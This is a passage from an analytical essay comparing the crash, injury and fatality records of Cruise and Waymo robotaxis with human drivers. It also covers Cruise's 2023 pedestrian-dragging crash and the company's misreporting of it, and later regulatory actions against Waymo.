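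Cummings's comparison with the average driver has another weakness. Her figure for that driver, 224 crashes per 100 million miles (2.24 per million), is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, which Cruise had good reason to reject. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars were serious enough that the police would normally have heard of them. If that share held for Cruise, its rate would fall from 30 crashes per million miles to 6.6. Counting every vehicle in a crash, at the 1.78 vehicles per crash that Scanlon and colleagues found, would raise the average driver's rate from 2.24 to 4.0. With both adjustments, Cruise would crash 1.7 times as often as the average driver instead of 13 times, and Waymo about half as often. These estimates are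 rough because the 22% is an average over several companies and the human rate covers the whole country.

Cummings told Land Line that Waymo was at best on par with ridehail drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as average drivers. In an interview for the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, she attributed the ridehail drivers' record to watching their phones for the next fare. That may explain part of the gap between ridehail and average drivers, but comparing company reports with police reports would produce much of it anyway.

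Cummings focused on the causes of the crashes rather than their rates. Land Line notes that the rate comparisons are not statistically significant, because driverless cars had covered only millions of miles. In nearly half of more than 200 crashes, another vehicle had hit the driverless car from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. Cummings attributes many of these rear-end crashes to phantom braking, when a car stops hard for an object that isn't there.

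The doubled share alone doesn't prove this. If 25 of every 100 human crashes are rear-end collisions, a driverless fleet that had just as many of these but avoided two-thirds of all other crashes would have 25 in 50. But Cummings also found that about half the crashes involved a car detecting something that wasn't there, and San Francisco's agencies cited a federal investigation document in which the regulator had noted sudden, unnecessary stops before many such crashes. If she is right, the driver behind is not always mainly to blame, and Cruise's claim that its cars were the primary contributor in 94% fewer collisions is too generous.

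### Injuries in San Francisco

The commission's staff wrote in a draft decision that Cruise had a "good safety record", based on five collisions in paid service, none with injuries. In May 2023, San Francisco's agencies responded that Cruise had driven only 87,283 miles under its permit for paid service, which meant a collision about every 17,500 miles. That rate is slightly better than the human benchmark Cruise published four months later, of one collision every 15,414 miles.

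Their more serious charge was that Cruise's cars had injury crashes at 6.3 times the national rate. From June to November 2022, the cars had four such crashes in 789,976 miles of automated driving, some of it with safety drivers. That is 506 per 100 million miles, compared with 80 injuries nationally. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.7 to 16 times the national rate. SFMTA and its partners called the analysis preliminary and urged the commission to bring in experts.

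Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, objected to this kind of comparison in its *Letter requesting human driver crash data* because crash rates differ so much between driving environments. According to KTVU's *SFMTA asks for more data, slower expansion of driverless cars*, when the commission considered Waymo's parallel application, it responded to the city's collision rates by saying that human drivers had been at fault. The industry group's objection is better, because the finding of fault again depended on descriptions that the companies had written.

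Uber's reports allow a fairer comparison, on the same streets. They contain 518 crashes with alleged injuries in 139 million miles, or 3.7 per million. At that rate, Uber's drivers would have had about three injury crashes over the distance the city examined, where Cruise had four. Drivers with Uber's crash rate would have four or more over that distance about a third of the time. Over Cruise's first million driverless miles, Uber's drivers would have had three or four, and Cruise reported one. Drivers with Uber's rate would have one or none about one time in nine. The injury data available in 2023 are therefore consistent with Cruise being safer than ridehail drivers, about as safe, or somewhat less safe.

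### Harm without a collision

Crash rates leave out some of the harm driverless cars cause. San Francisco's agencies provided 18 fire department reports of driverless cars, mostly Cruise's, interfering with emergency work. In January 2023, a firefighter had to smash a Cruise car's window to stop it at a fire scene. In March, two human drivers collided while trying to get past a disabled Cruise car. That would not count as a Cruise collision unless one of them also hit the Cruise car. A car's crash record would also leave out a death that occurred because the car had delayed a fire engine.

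Reports of such incidents involving driverless Cruise cars rose from about 14 a month in late 2022 to 38 a month in early 2023. The agencies lacked complete mileage figures, so they could not tell whether the cars were getting worse or there were just more of them. The Public Utilities Commission's August 2023 resolution approving Cruise's expansion acknowledged "continued and emerging challenges" in public safety and data reporting, but left them to a later rulemaking.

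## The October 2023 crash and the evidence since then

On the night of 2 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the commission's vote, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise lost its driverless permits three weeks later. Waymo kept operating, and by June 2026 it had driven 271 million driverless miles. That is enough to settle some of the questions that Vogt and his critics had argued over when they had data from only a few million miles.

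### The danger that crash rates leave out

The Cruise car made its worst mistake after the collision:

1. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing the street, and then fled.
2. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her too.
3. The car came to a stop.
4. Its software misread the collision as an impact to the side of the car, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic.
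5. The car drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath it, and stopped again.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger write in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that the dragging probably injured her further. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise's 2023 measures would have recorded very little of this. The human driver who fled contributed most to the crash, so it would not have counted as a collision where Cruise's car was the primary contributor. It would have added one to the count of all collisions and one to the count of those with a meaningful risk of injury, the same as if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

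In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. Vogt's defenders can claim this ability to repair a whole fleet at once as an advantage. But Cruise also estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The first million miles, on which Cruise based its safety claims, had at most a one-in-ten chance of exposing such a fault. At the estimated rate, a fleet of a million robotaxis driving 50 billion miles a year would have had between 500 and 5,000 such crashes each year, while human drivers kill about 500 people over that distance.

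The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise disputed this. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate, reported that employees had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. It also found that employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already accepted a $1.5 million penalty from the federal road-safety regulator.

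That false report is also a problem for the statistics. Lee (2023) and Teoh and colleagues (2026) both judged crashes from descriptions the companies wrote, and a reader cannot tell from a description what the company left out.

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and GM ended the robotaxi service 13 months later, citing cost and competition. The crash was therefore not the only reason the service ended, but it took Cruise's cars off the road just when Vogt wanted to add many more. Kalra had warned in 2017 that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. Lost trust delayed Cruise but did not halt the industry. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

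Waymo has since faced a similar dispute about dangers that don't show up as crashes. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. But driving can be hazardous without causing a collision, and a crash rate doesn't count these incidents, however close the cars were to a road crew.

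Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June recall after cars had driven past ramp closures into work sites. The DMV told KQED that similar incidents in May were followed by restrictions and corrective measures, and that the November incidents came after these (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

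Another case involves school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal regulator is examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and most of the reported incidents came after the company said its corrective software was fully deployed. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and without per-mile rates for both, it is hard to say who does it more. Still, both cases weaken the argument that a company can correct an error in every car at once, because the new software it sends them may not work.

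### Waymo's crash rate, and Cruise's

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have made the best independent comparison so far. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, which left 736 with usable descriptions. Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company's involvement. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

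Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the result would hold even if many of those judgments were wrong. Waymo would have matched human drivers at about 203 police-reportable crashes. It would have reached that number only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor, or nearly half.

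Cummings suspects that phantom braking causes many rear-end crashes. In the study, however, Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although that difference could be due to chance. The Waymo result also doesn't rule out the problem in Cruise's cars, which Cummings studied too.

The results differ a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the estimate is based on 25 crashes and has a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

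Waymo's own researchers found larger reductions in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. Waymo lists 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. On its safety page, which now covers 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The page's figures include crashes regardless of fault, which avoids the problem with Cruise's primary-contributor claim.

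At first sight Waymo and IIHS agree closely on injuries, but they get there with very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all areas | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, all areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| IIHS, San Francisco area | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, San Francisco area | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo counts every alleged injury, however slight. It also raises the human benchmark, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes and because its cars drive mostly in busy districts where crashes are more common. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they help make the San Francisco benchmark more than five times the IIHS figure, so we can be more confident that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than in the exact percentage. Waymo still has 55% fewer in the least favourable comparison, which uses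 Waymo's higher rate for its own cars and IIHS's lower rate for people.

An empty car also has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS count were unoccupied. Waymo makes the good point that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% as well. The company also cites an insurance study that partly addresses Koopman's complaint that the real alternative to a robotaxi is a modern car with automatic braking. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and 92% fewer than human drivers in general.

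Carol Flannagan, who led the research behind Cruise's human benchmark in 2023, said in Waymo's June 2026 safety update that Waymo was now driving enough miles for direct comparisons with human drivers. Vogt was right on the narrow question of whether a driverless fleet can crash less than human drivers on city streets.

That doesn't mean he was right about Cruise. IIHS gave no crash rate for the company because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate one. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless service, nearly all of them in 2023. Cruise would have needed about 15 million driverless miles to match that year's human rate in the San Francisco area, which was 2.72 per million miles. Its cars had covered roughly 4 million by September. If the total reached 5 million before the suspension, Cruise had 8.2 such crashes per million miles, three times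 the human rate and more than three times Waymo's rate in the same area that year.

The comparison with human drivers is harsh on Cruise, which drove mostly in the dense centre, while the human rate also covers the suburbs. The comparison with Waymo has less of this problem, and Cruise still does poorly. Two companies with permits from the same agencies, in the same city and year, seem to have had very different safety records. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to companies other than Waymo, or to places where Waymo has not yet driven.

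The evidence on blame is more favorable to Cruise. The researchers judged its car the primary contributor in 6 of the 41 crashes and possibly in 3 more, or 15% to 22%. Cruise had claimed that its cars were the primary contributor in 2 of 23 crashes, or 9%, over its first million miles. These results are compatible because the numbers of crashes are so small, and both are far below the 50% that Cruise assumed for human drivers.

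### Whether the cars save lives

Vogt's argument was about deaths, and deaths are rare enough that even Waymo's mileage is barely sufficient. Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the minimum in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet is as deadly as human drivers, with *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when

*n* = 3.0 / *r*

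At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive *n* = 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it is less deadly than human drivers. (*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* overstated the confidence for a similar distance as 99%.) One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 275 million miles, and people had died in crashes that involved them. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed him. The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash, but both deaths belong in a comparison with human drivers, because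 the human death rate also includes crashes that involved blameless drivers.

A closer comparison uses IIHS data on human drivers, who were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo doesn't publish its own count of fatal crashes, but its percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death. At most three should therefore have been fatal, unless some cases still lack a police report.

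| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Compared with 6 for human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% fewer | 39% to 100% fewer |
| 1 | 83% fewer | 7% to nearly 100% fewer |
| 2 | 67% fewer | 96% fewer to 21% more |
| 3 | 50% fewer | 90% fewer to 47% more |

Counting the two known deaths, the data favour Waymo but don't rule out that its cars are as deadly as human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

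The case for fewer deaths therefore rests on serious injuries, where the evidence is much stronger. The fleet had three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, a reduction of at least 85% even after allowing for chance. A fleet that avoids nearly all such crashes probably also avoids many fatal ones, particularly since its cars don't speed and have no drunk drivers. But a rare fault like Cruise's might still cause a few terrible crashes in a fleet with a very good average safety record.

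More recent events could change the numbers slightly. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. The Cruise crash in San Francisco began in a similar way, but the issue there was what the driverless car did afterwards, and the headline facts from Dallas don't show what the Waymo did. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a November collision that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating. If both Phoenix Waymos counted as serious crashes, the total would rise from three to five, and the reduction would still be about 91%, even without the miles driven since June.

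In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries, assuming that each crash it avoided would have injured at least one person. The figure is the difference between the 183 crashes that happened and the roughly 1,024 expected from human drivers, which includes the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the difference is about 510. The number of lives saved is far smaller by any method. At the national death rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's entire distance, so even a perfect fleet would have saved about three lives.

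David Zipper, who writes about transport, made the sceptical case in Bloomberg in January 2026. Sceptics like him doubt that robotaxis have been shown to save lives. The table above supports that doubt for deaths, but not for serious injuries. Like Koopman in 2023, they point to safer streets and better transit as alternatives, to which Waymo replies that society can have these and robotaxis. The sceptics also fear that cheap robotaxi rides will put more cars on the road.

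The worry that driverless cars will cause more crashes by adding traffic is weaker than it was in 2023. Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. More driving could still increase congestion and reduce bus ridership, but those objections are separate from safety.

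The delay argument has returned in a stronger form because its supporters can now cite Waymo's record. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in the New York Times in December 2025 that the results were a public-health breakthrough, and compared them with a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment plainly works. The analogy is good, but it is awkward for Vogt. When a trial succeeds, regulators approve the drug that the researchers tested. In 2023 Cruise was asking for roughly the equivalent of approval for a competitor's drug because it treats the same disease.

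Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and estimates that this prevents one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days. Stopping the whole fleet for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes and, at the national rate, up to two more deaths, far more than the 0.075 deaths at stake when the DMV halved Cruise's fleet. But no regulator proposes to stop the whole fleet. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities. California's order removes its cars only from freeways, which both Waymo and IIHS leave out of their comparisons, and still allows them on the surface streets where Waymo has shown that they crash less than people do.
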